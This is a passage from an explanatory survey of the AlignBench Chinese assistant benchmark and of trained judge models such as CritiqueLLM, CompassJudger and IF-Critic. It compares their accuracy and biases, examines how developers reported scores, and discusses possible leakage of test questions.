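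### CritiqueVLM learns from human scores

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained such a judge for *AlignMMBench*, another project from Tsinghua and Zhipu, which tests assistants that answer Chinese questions about images. The benchmark has 1,054 images and 4,978 questions, many of them rewordings of one another, in 13 tasks that range from describing a picture to solving a physics problem. Unlike AlignBench, it includes multi-turn conversations. In one task, the user points out a mistake and the assistant must correct it. GPT-4o, the best model overall, averaged 5.50 on that task but 6.63 on ordinary follow-up questions.

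Like CritiqueLLM, the judge, CritiqueVLM, is a fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B. It cannot see the images, so it relies on reference answers detailed enough to replace them. Annotators who could see the images scored two image models' responses from 1 to 10 and explained their scores. Since most of the responses were poor, the team added reworded reference answers so that the judge would also learn from good ones. They trained the judge on 90% of the scored responses, tested it on the rest, and ran a second test on responses from GPT-4, which was absent from the training data.

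| Judge | Average error, held-out responses | Correlation | Average error, GPT-4's responses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritiqueVLM | 0.818 | 0.846 | 1.146 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4 | 1.256 | 0.839 | 1.486 | 0.770 |
| ChatGPT | 1.720 | 0.572 | 2.473 | 0.404 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 2.424 | 0.230 | 3.237 | 0.103 |

The ACL version of *AlignMMBench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CritiqueVLM's error is 34.8% lower than GPT-4's. That figure matches the first test, which was probably easier because different wordings of one question could fall on both sides of the split. On GPT-4's responses, the reduction is 23%.

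CritiqueLLM's and GPT-4's scores correlate almost equally with the annotators' scores, so CritiqueLLM's main advantage is that it learned how generous the annotators were, which correlation does not measure. GPT-4 had no examples to learn this from. CritiqueLLM is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants a 6 to mean what the annotators meant by it, but it is hardly better than GPT-4 at telling which response is best.

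### CompassJudger and the limits of fixed formats

Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory describe a different weakness of open judges, including Auto-J, in *CompassJudger-1*: most work only with the tasks and formats in their training data. They mention CritiqueLLM as a replacement for GPT-4 on AlignBench. They wanted a judge that could follow any benchmark's instructions, so they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 900,000 examples that mixed judgements with general instructions.

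On the Chinese part of a set of human votes, the 14B judge agreed with voters 61.5% of the time and GPT-4o 60.8%, a difference of about five votes across about 750 pairs. In a second test, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's verdicts on four benchmarks as correct and concluded that their judges reach over 95% of GPT-4o's ability. Like the similar figure for CritiqueLLM, this one comes from correlations between scores for whole models. On individual verdicts, the 7B, 14B and 32B judges matched GPT-4o only 69% to 72% of the time.

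AlignBench was one of the four benchmarks, but Cao and colleagues changed its grading to pairwise comparison because they considered its reference answers outdated. On its questions, their 32B judge's verdicts matched GPT-4o's 85.7% of the time. The verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Chat, a larger general model without their training, matched 87.8% of the time.

Later researchers dealt with the errors that a judge copies from its teacher. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used cases with known correct verdicts, such as exam questions with fixed answers. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write several analyses of each case and kept only those that ended in the correct verdict, an outside check that Eval-Instruct lacks.

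Zhang and colleagues also gave the verdict more weight in training. CritiqueLLM's training treats the verdict like any other token in a critique of several hundred. *CompassJudger-2* adds a separate penalty at the point where the judge states its choice:

penalty = max(0, γ − log *P*(correct verdict) + log *P*(wrong verdict))

The penalty disappears once the log-probability of the correct verdict exceeds that of the wrong one by the margin γ.

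The resulting 7B judge averaged 72.11 on four tests, slightly ahead of two much larger general models, DeepSeek-V3 (71.86) and Qwen3-235B (71.91). It leads only because of RewardBench, which Zhang and colleagues themselves criticise for its outdated data and for the number of models that overfit it. Without that test, the judge averages 65.8, DeepSeek-V3 67.4 and Qwen3-235B 67.7. One of the remaining tests, the team's own JudgerBenchV2, has questions in both Chinese and English. But it favours the two general models, because both were on the panel of three whose majority vote set the correct answers.

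### Criteria written for each question

AlignBench scores every writing task on the same five dimensions, so richness and creativity count for a legal notice as much as for a poem. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write five criteria for each request. For a summary of a company's quarterly results, one criterion might be whether the figures match the report the user supplied. The benchmark, from Alibaba and two universities, has 1,239 writing requests in Chinese and English. A fine-tuned 7B model scores each response without a reference answer, rating it from 1 to 10 on each criterion separately and then averaging the ratings.

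This method agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 65% and 59% for two sets of fixed criteria. The comparison tested only the criteria, so it does not show how the 7B judge would compare with a large general model using the same criteria. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a project on generating very long texts, adopted the judge and describes the judge's 50,000 training examples as human-annotated, but Wu, Mei and colleagues say they collected the examples using language models.

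The judge was also used to select training data. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on WritingBench rose from 7.43 to 8.49, above ChatGPT-4o's 8.16, after fine-tuning on the half of a dataset that the judge rated higher. But the same judge graded the test, so part of the improvement may come from writing in a style that this judge scores highly.

### IF-Critic and checklists

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, narrowed the judge's task further. Five of the nine authors had worked on CritiqueLLM. Their judge decides only whether a response meets each requirement in the user's instructions. A request for a formal apology in under a hundred characters, for example, yields a checklist of three items: it is an apology, it is formal, and it is short enough. One model writes the checklist, and IF-Critic then explains and decides every item in a single pass. If *j*ₖ is 1 when the response meets requirement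 *k* and 0 when it does not, the score for *n* requirements is

*r* = (*j*₁ + *j*₂ + … + *j*ₙ) / *n*

An apology that is formal but too long gets 2/3.

Wen and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and checked its critiques much more thoroughly than Eval-Instruct checks GPT-4's. DeepSeek-R1 wrote five critiques of each response. Two other models checked these for errors, and a script counted characters when a requirement concerned length, because language models count badly. The team then took the majority verdict on each requirement and discarded verdicts that fewer than three-quarters of the critiques supported. In a manual check of 353 requirements, 96% of the final verdicts were correct. Training on the unfiltered critiques made the judge clearly worse on all four tests.

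Wen and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge finds. They averaged this with the F1 score for requirements that the response met. IF-Critic, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 0.866. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.857, o4-mini scored 0.849 and IF-Critic's teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.815, each with the better of two prompts.

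IF-Critic's lead over Gemini depends on the one test that the team drew from its own data. Across the other three tests, Gemini averages 0.871 and IF-Critic 0.865. On the Chinese questions from Multi-IF, where a program determines the correct verdicts, both Gemini and o4-mini do better than IF-Critic. A 14B judge that roughly matches such models is still a considerable advance on CritiqueLLM, which came close to GPT-4 only in ranking whole models. However, IF-Critic's task is also much narrower.

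Like CritiqueLLM, IF-Critic is also used to improve other models, with its scores serving as rewards in training. Training with IF-Critic raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the first turn of Multi-IF from 76.1 to 81.9. Using QwQ-32B, a larger general model, as the judge raised it to 78.6 and took about three times as long. A program marks Multi-IF, so this gain cannot come from a judge's preferences, as the gains in the CritiqueLLM experiment could. Wen and colleagues warn that IF-Critic may still favour long responses or its own model family. Such a bias could do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

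## How Chinese developers have used the benchmark

Liu and colleagues released AlignBench with results for 17 models, using gpt-4-0613 as the judge. Their code repository also has totals from CritiqueLLM. In this table, the reasoning average covers mathematics and logic, and the language average covers the other six categories.

| Model | Reasoning | Language | Total | Total from CritiqueLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
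| gpt-4-1106-preview | 7.73 | 8.29 | 8.01 | 7.58 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 7.47 | 7.59 | 7.53 | 6.83 |
| chatglm-turbo | 5.00 | 7.49 | 6.24 | 6.36 |
| erniebot-3.5 | 5.15 | 7.13 | 6.14 | 5.91 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 5.35 | 6.82 | 6.08 | 5.68 |
| chatglm-pro | 4.65 | 7.01 | 5.83 | 5.73 |
| SparkDesk v2 | 4.73 | 6.76 | 5.74 | 5.51 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 4.81 | 6.63 | 5.72 | 5.41 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 3.92 | 6.59 | 5.25 | 5.26 |
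| ChatGLM3-6B | 3.85 | 6.10 | 4.97 | 5.01 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 3.66 | 6.28 | 4.97 | 5.05 |
| InternLM-20B | 3.66 | 6.26 | 4.96 | 4.97 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 3.73 | 6.09 | 4.91 | 4.74 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 3.39 | 5.58 | 4.48 | 4.57 |
| InternLM-Chat-7B | 2.56 | 4.75 | 3.65 | 3.24 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 2.68 | 4.46 | 3.57 | 3.44 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chinese-Chat | 2.47 | 4.23 | 3.35 | 3.14 |

These models are now obsolete, but the results show where Chinese assistants stood in late 2023. On language, chatglm-turbo came within 0.10 points of gpt-4-0613, but no Chinese model averaged more than 5.15 on reasoning, compared with 7.47 for gpt-4-0613.

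The last column is also relevant to CritiqueLLM's self-preference bias. When CritiqueLLM replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the four ChatGLM models gained 0.04 points on average and the other 13 lost 0.24. GPT-4 may have favoured OpenAI's models, which could explain some of that loss, but the ten models from neither family still lost 0.16. Although the two Baichuan models also rose slightly, the overall pattern is what one would expect from a judge built on ChatGLM. The change of judge also widened chatglm-turbo's lead over ERNIE Bot from 0.10 points to 0.45.

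### Scores in release reports

Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that the developers of ChatGLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi, Baichuan and Abab adopted AlignBench. The abstract cites no reports of this, and the evidence from the developers is uneven.

*ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the report on Zhipu's GLM-4 models, describes AlignBench as one of the company's own benchmarks. It uses version 1.1, so the corrected dataset existed by June 2024. The report claims the highest overall score for the May 2024 version of GLM-4, but that model and GPT-4 Turbo (2024-04-09) both scored 8.00. Recalculating the totals from the category averages puts GLM-4 ahead by less than 0.003. The report also claims that GLM-4 "significantly outperforms" its rivals in logic and language understanding. GLM-4's lead over the best non-Zhipu model was 0.18 points in logic, 0.15 in Chinese understanding and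 0.06 in fundamental language.

Zhipu's progress since chatglm-turbo is more impressive than that narrow lead. Its best total rose by 1.76 points in about half a year. About five-sixths of the gain came from reasoning, where the average rose from 5.00 to 7.92, while the language average rose from 7.49 to 8.09. The change of dataset probably explains little of the gain, since gpt-4-1106-preview had almost the same reasoning average on both versions.

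Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) includes AlignBench among five tests of human preference and instruction following. Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored 8.27, up from 7.28 for Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, and the 7B model rose from 6.20 to 7.21. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta trained mostly on English, scored 7.42, higher than the older 72B Qwen model. Its lead may come largely from mathematics and logic, which make up half the total score, since Llama was also well ahead on two separate maths tests.

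The Qwen team also ran a private Chinese test covering knowledge, exams, comprehension, coding, maths and reasoning. Seven Qwen models have scores on both tests, and 19 of the 21 possible pairs of models rank in the same order on both. In the other two pairs, the models' AlignBench scores differ by only 0.02 and 0.08 points. This agreement supports AlignBench because the two tests use different questions. But all seven models come from one company, so the result does not rule out a bias for or against other developers.

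The same report lists GLM-4-9B-Chat at 7.01, just below Qwen2-7B-Instruct at 7.21. The GLM model's figures for AlignBench and five other benchmarks are identical to those Zhipu published, so the Qwen team almost certainly copied them instead of testing the model. Zhipu's score is for version 1.1 of AlignBench, but the Qwen report gives no dataset version or judge with its AlignBench scores, so part of the 0.20-point lead could come from a difference in procedure.

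For the other developers on the list, there is less to go on:

- **DeepSeek:** In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects model scores, ranked a DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters second of four on AlignBench. The leader had 8.16 and the four averaged 7.69, so the DeepSeek model must have scored between about 7.5 and 8.2. The website marks all four scores as self-reported and none as verified.
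- **Yi:** The Qwen2 report gives Yi-1.5-34B-Chat 7.20 and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat 6.90, but these appear as competitors' scores.
- **Baichuan:** The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), from October of that year, compares its main models on tests such as Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Its comparison tables have no AlignBench column.
- **Abab:** This is the model line of the company MiniMax. Liu and colleagues name it as an adopter without giving a score.

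Some developers not on the list also used AlignBench. Tencent's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) reports results on AlignBench and four other alignment tests and claims the best overall performance across the five. This does not establish that the model came first on AlignBench itself.

### Developers who used CritiqueLLM

On 12 December 2023, Liu and colleagues opened a website where developers could submit responses and get CritiqueLLM's grades in about five minutes. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (March 2024) gives CritiqueLLM total scores of 6.1 for InternLM2-Chat-7B and 6.8 for the 20B model. The scores of the six older models in the same table match the CritiqueLLM column above after rounding, so the InternLM2 scores are on the same scale, where gpt-4-0613 has 6.83.

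InternLM2-Chat-20B, an open model, scored nearly the same total as gpt-4-0613. It averaged 7.97 on language, against 7.26 for gpt-4-0613, but only 5.57 on reasoning, against 6.41. Because it did better in the categories where a judge has more discretion, the similar totals don't show that it had caught up with GPT-4. The InternLM2 report makes a more modest comparison with GPT-3.5, which scored 5.7.

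*52B to 1T* (2024) describes another model graded this way, the 52-billion-parameter Tele-FLM-Chat. Its developers fine-tuned it on only 30,000 examples, many of them mathematical, and report that it reached 91% of GPT-4's performance and 82% of gpt-4-1106-preview's. Multiplying each percentage by CritiqueLLM's score for the corresponding model gives a total of about 6.2 in both cases.

The 91% figure depends heavily on the judge. CritiqueLLM gave chatglm-turbo 93% of gpt-4-0613's score, while GPT-4 as judge gave it 83%. A developer who reports a percentage of GPT-4's score can therefore gain ten points by choosing a judge that is harder on GPT-4. The Tele-FLM team may not have intended this, since the website made CritiqueLLM the convenient choice, but a reader who doesn't notice which judge was used would overestimate how close the model was to GPT-4.

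### Comparing training methods

Developers have also used AlignBench to test whether a training method works. This use demands less of the benchmark, because the same judge can grade the same model before and after a change.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), another Zhipu project, compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, with two methods that then train it on people's preferences. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the assistant to write responses that score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips the reward model and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Both methods raised the AlignBench scores of a 32B ChatGLM model across many tasks.

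The team had the models choose the most likely token at every step instead of using AlignBench's two temperatures. This removes a source of random variation and treats all versions of the model alike, but the scores are not quite comparable with those on the leaderboard, particularly in writing and role play, where the official temperature is 0.7.

The gains were larger in writing, open-ended questions and role play than in maths and logic. The paper attributes this to the reward model, which seemed better suited to creative tasks. But writing and open-ended questions are among the categories where GPT-4's scores agreed least with human ratings, so some of the improvement may be in qualities that GPT-4 scores higher than people do. In a direct comparison on creative writing, the PPO version won 40% of the time, tied 52% and lost 8%, which suggests at least part of the gain was real.

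InternLM2's developers ran several benchmarks before and after preference training, which makes for a more revealing test. One of them, IFEval, uses a script to check whether a response follows instructions such as including a keyword or writing in capital letters.

| Test | How responses get a score | 7B before | 7B after | 20B before | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench | CritiqueLLM, out of 10 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
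| MT-Bench | Judge model, out of 10 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo, win rate (%) | 6.9 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| CompassArena | GPT-4 Turbo, win rate (%) | 14.1 | 28.7 | 15.2 | 31.4 |
| IFEval | Script, accuracy (%) | 48.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

Every score from a judge model rose, while IFEval, the only benchmark scored by a script, fell. IFEval is in English and tests narrow requirements, so the models may well have become more helpful overall while following formatting instructions less closely. Or preference training may have taught them a style that judge models score highly, such as fuller answers with more explanation. AlignBench can't distinguish between these explanations, because its judge might reward both. A developer using only AlignBench would have seen the 20B model gain 1.5 points and missed its drop of 6.5 percentage points on IFEval.

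### Testing public training data

Researchers outside the large companies use AlignBench mainly to compare datasets and open models. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, fine-tuned five base models on various public datasets and had GPT-4o grade the results on AlignBench. With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, five of the datasets gave these totals:

| Fine-tuning data | Reasoning | Language | Total |
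|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT-4-ZH | 3.99 | 4.75 | 4.37 |
| MOSS-SFT | 3.73 | 4.82 | 4.27 |
| COIG-CQIA | 3.65 | 4.31 | 3.98 |
| Firefly | 3.38 | 4.37 | 3.87 |
| COIG | 2.84 | 4.03 | 3.43 |

Every row uses the same base model and judge, so this is a much better comparison than one between separate release reports. The choice of data changes the score by nearly a point, which is large enough to matter. But GPT-4 wrote the responses in Alpaca-GPT-4-ZH, the dataset with the highest total of the five, so some of its lead may come from AlignBench's possible bias towards GPT-4's style.

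*COIG-P* similarly used AlignBench to test whether its collection of Chinese preference data improved open models more than earlier collections did, and reported gains of 2% to 12%. GPT-4o is a strict judge, but this does little to distort the comparison because the same strictness applied to the models before and after training.

*YuLan* (2024), which introduces an open model from Renmin University of China, uses AlignBench to test alignment in Chinese and AlpacaEval to test it in English. Among the existing models it tested, Baichuan-13B-Chat did best in Chinese, which the paper attributes to human-annotated training data. The paper also finds the models' alignment differs considerably between the two languages. Language is only one possible reason, because the two benchmarks also grade responses differently.

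### Which scores can be compared

This table collects the main scores published since the original leaderboard. A dash means that the score appears without a dataset version or judge.

| Model | Source and date | Dataset | Judge | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Chat-20B | *InternLM2 Technical Report*, March 2024 | — | CritiqueLLM | 6.8 | Release and training comparison |
| InternLM2-Chat-7B | *InternLM2 Technical Report*, March 2024 | — | CritiqueLLM | 6.1 | Release and training comparison |
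| GLM-4 (0520) | Zeng and colleagues, June 2024 | 1.1 | GPT-4 | 8.00 | Release |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | Zeng and colleagues, June 2024 | 1.1 | GPT-4 | 7.01 | Release |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | *Qwen2 Technical Report*, July 2024 | — | — | 8.27 | Release |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B-Instruct | *Qwen2 Technical Report*, July 2024 | — | — | 7.36 | Release |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | *Qwen2 Technical Report*, July 2024 | — | — | 7.21 | Release |
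| Tele-FLM-Chat | *52B to 1T*, July 2024 | — | CritiqueLLM | About 6.2 (calculated) | Developer's own test |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | LLM Stats, June 2026 | — | — | 8.16 | Developer's own figure |
| DeepSeek, 236B | LLM Stats, June 2026 | — | — | 7.5 to 8.2 (calculated) | Developer's own figure |
| ChatGLM3-6B | *COIG-P*, 2025 | — | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 3.46 | Test of preference data |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five datasets | *TaP*, June 2025 | — | GPT-4o | 3.43 to 4.37 | Test of fine-tuning data |
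| Qwen2.5-14B, Infinity-Instruct data | *TaP*, June 2025 | — | GPT-4o | 5.48 | Test of fine-tuning data |

Scores within one report are usually comparable, apart from those the developer copied from elsewhere. The InternLM2 and Tele-FLM scores can also be compared with each other and with CritiqueLLM's 2023 totals, if the team behind the website did not change the judge in the meantime. The scores GPT-4o gave in *TaP* and *COIG-P* are on a different scale from all of these, so Qwen2.5-14B, at 5.48, only looks worse than the much older Qwen-14B-Chat, at 5.72.

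The effect of the dataset version is easier to estimate, because Zhipu's report includes two of the OpenAI models from the original leaderboard.

| Category | gpt-4-1106-preview, original | Version 1.1 | gpt-4-0613, original | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.80 | 7.85 | 7.56 | 7.54 |
| Logical reasoning | 7.66 | 7.66 | 7.37 | 7.17 |
| Professional knowledge | 8.65 | 7.95 | 7.94 | 7.29 |
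| Task-oriented role play | 8.47 | 8.46 | 7.51 | 8.20 |
| **Total, all categories** | **8.01** | **7.90** | **7.53** | **7.46** |

Zeng and colleagues note that almost all models score lower on version 1.1. Scores fall most in professional knowledge, by 0.70 and 0.65 points, which makes sense because the new version improved the references for factual questions. If annotators missed errors that GPT-4 had introduced into the old references, those errors may have raised the scores of GPT-4's own responses.

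Better references less easily explain why the role-play score rose by 0.69 for one model but not the other. Perhaps the models wrote new responses, or Zhipu used another version of GPT-4 as the judge. A half-point difference in one category between reports may therefore mean little, even when the total scores have barely changed.

It is therefore unclear whether Qwen2-72B-Instruct, at 8.27, outperforms GLM-4, at 8.00. If the Qwen team used the original dataset, the change of version might account for about 0.1 of the 0.27-point gap. A difference in judges could account for the rest, and GLM-4 might even score higher if the same judge graded both models.

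### Scores near 8

Total scores have clustered near 8. On the original leaderboard, 1.77 points separated first place from third. In Zhipu's table from June 2024, eight of the ten models scored between 7.46 and 8.00, including Claude 3 Opus (7.53) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (7.47). Qwen2-72B (8.27) and Qwen2.5-72B (8.16) scored slightly higher, so 8 is not a strict limit, but fixing the reference answer's score at 8 leaves little room to separate strong models.

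The two Qwen scores also suggest that the total had become a poor measure of progress. Alibaba's newer model scored 0.11 points lower, but this is weak evidence that it was worse. GPT-4's scores fell by about the same amount between the two versions of the dataset, and neither Qwen score is reported with the version used.

Category scores still show differences that the totals hide. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 8.00 overall, only 0.10 more than the November 2023 version, but its mathematics score rose by 0.47 and its writing score fell by 0.78. Zeng and colleagues report that results on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 64.3% to 73.4% between the same two versions, so the improvement in mathematics was real. A developer choosing a model for calculations would learn much more from the category scores than from the totals.

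Other tests that grade each response separately, such as MT-Bench, have the same problem. Baichuan's developers retrained Alibaba's Qwen2-72B base model and compared the result, Qwen2-Nova-72B, with Alibaba's own assistant. Baichuan's version scored 9.23 on MT-Bench, and Alibaba's scored 9.12. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, Baichuan's version had a win rate of 75.1%, compared with 48.1% for Alibaba's. The larger gap on Arena-Hard gives a developer a far clearer signal that something has changed, but it does not prove that people would notice a larger improvement, because a judge's preferences can affect comparisons too.

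### Possible leakage

AlignBench's questions and reference answers have been publicly available in a single file since November 2023. A developer who collects training text from the web could include the file by accident. Training on it could especially help a model's score because it pairs each question with an answer that the judge treats as good, and a model that reproduced a reference word for word should get an 8.

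Even partial leakage could change a ranking. If a model had memorised the references to a tenth of the questions in every category and so scored 8 on them instead of 5, its total would rise by 0.3, more than the difference between Qwen2-72B and GLM-4. The bunching of scores near 8 could therefore reflect leakage as well as better models and the limit of the scale.

The release reports for GLM-4, Qwen2 and InternLM2 offer no way to tell these apart, because they give no estimate of leakage beside their AlignBench scores. Zeng and colleagues write that contaminated training data had made results on HumanEval, an older coding test, less trustworthy, so they added a newer coding benchmark. They mention no similar precaution when discussing AlignBench.

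Zhipu's training methods add to the concern about using scenarios from its own chat service. Zeng and colleagues found that authentic human prompts and interactions were vital to the quality of fine-tuning, more so than template-based prompts or model-written responses. The report describes the later training data as a mixture of in-house annotation and proprietary third-party data. It does not mention the service's log, so there is still no evidence of overlap.

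Some developers screen their training data. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team removed reasoning examples whose responses looked too similar to possible validation items. This reduces the risk of contamination at one stage of training, but would not catch a benchmark question that had entered during pre-training on web text.

Developers could easily test whether a model has learned the benchmark file by checking its answers for errors from the original references. Such a model might, for example, answer "Japan" to the question about China's neighbours. One such answer could be an ordinary mistake, but if a model repeated many of the errors that version 1.1 later corrected, that would be hard to explain unless it had learned the file. Developers could also write new questions in the same eight categories and check whether the model's scores drop. They would need to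 test several older models too, in case the new questions were harder.

Leaked test questions are less of a problem when comparing training methods, since both versions of a model usually share the same pre-training data, including any leaked text. But a team that tries ten training recipes and keeps the one with the best AlignBench score has fitted its choice to these 683 questions, even if none of them appeared in the training data.

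### What developers report instead

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) names MT-Bench and Arena-Hard as tests of preference and instruction following, but not AlignBench, which the Qwen2 report had included. That passage doesn't explain the change. Alibaba still used AlignBench at that point, since LLM Stats lists a self-reported score for Qwen2.5-72B.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (November 2025) lists four other tests in its alignment rows, again without explanation: IFEval, Arena-Hard v2, Creative Writing v3 and WritingBench. These rows compare Qwen's image-capable models with its text-only ones, and they separate models that AlignBench might well have scored close together. The original Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct won 24.8% of its Arena-Hard comparisons and a later version won 69.0%, while their IFEval scores were 83.7 and 84.7. A team deciding whether its latest round of training had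 worked would find the Arena-Hard results much more useful, provided it trusted the judge.

None of the four tests is specifically about Chinese, although WritingBench includes Chinese requests. They cover writing and instruction following well but lack questions like AlignBench's on idioms, characters and Chinese history. A laboratory that relies on them could miss a decline in a model's knowledge of these subjects.

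Some developers also use private tests. The Qwen2 team considered open benchmarks far from sufficient and built its own Chinese and English test sets. Tele-FLM's developers have an internal benchmark, TeleEval, which they describe as similar to AlignBench in organisation and mechanism. Private questions are less likely to leak, and a company can replace them when its models improve. But outsiders cannot check the questions or the grading, so they have to trust the company's reported results.

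Developers now also use task-specific criteria to grade responses during training. For Qwen3, Alibaba built a reward system covering more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, and used automatically generated checklists to assess responses for its fine-tuning data. AlignBench's dimensions are based on the same idea, though nothing indicates that the team took it from AlignBench.

Researchers still use AlignBench. *TaP* and *COIG-P* used it in 2025, and *OPERA* in 2026. Such studies mostly compare versions of small or medium-sized open models, which score well below 8 and still have room to improve. Far fewer public scores are available for leading models. In June 2026 LLM Stats listed only four models on AlignBench, fewer than a quarter as many as Liu and colleagues tested in 2023.
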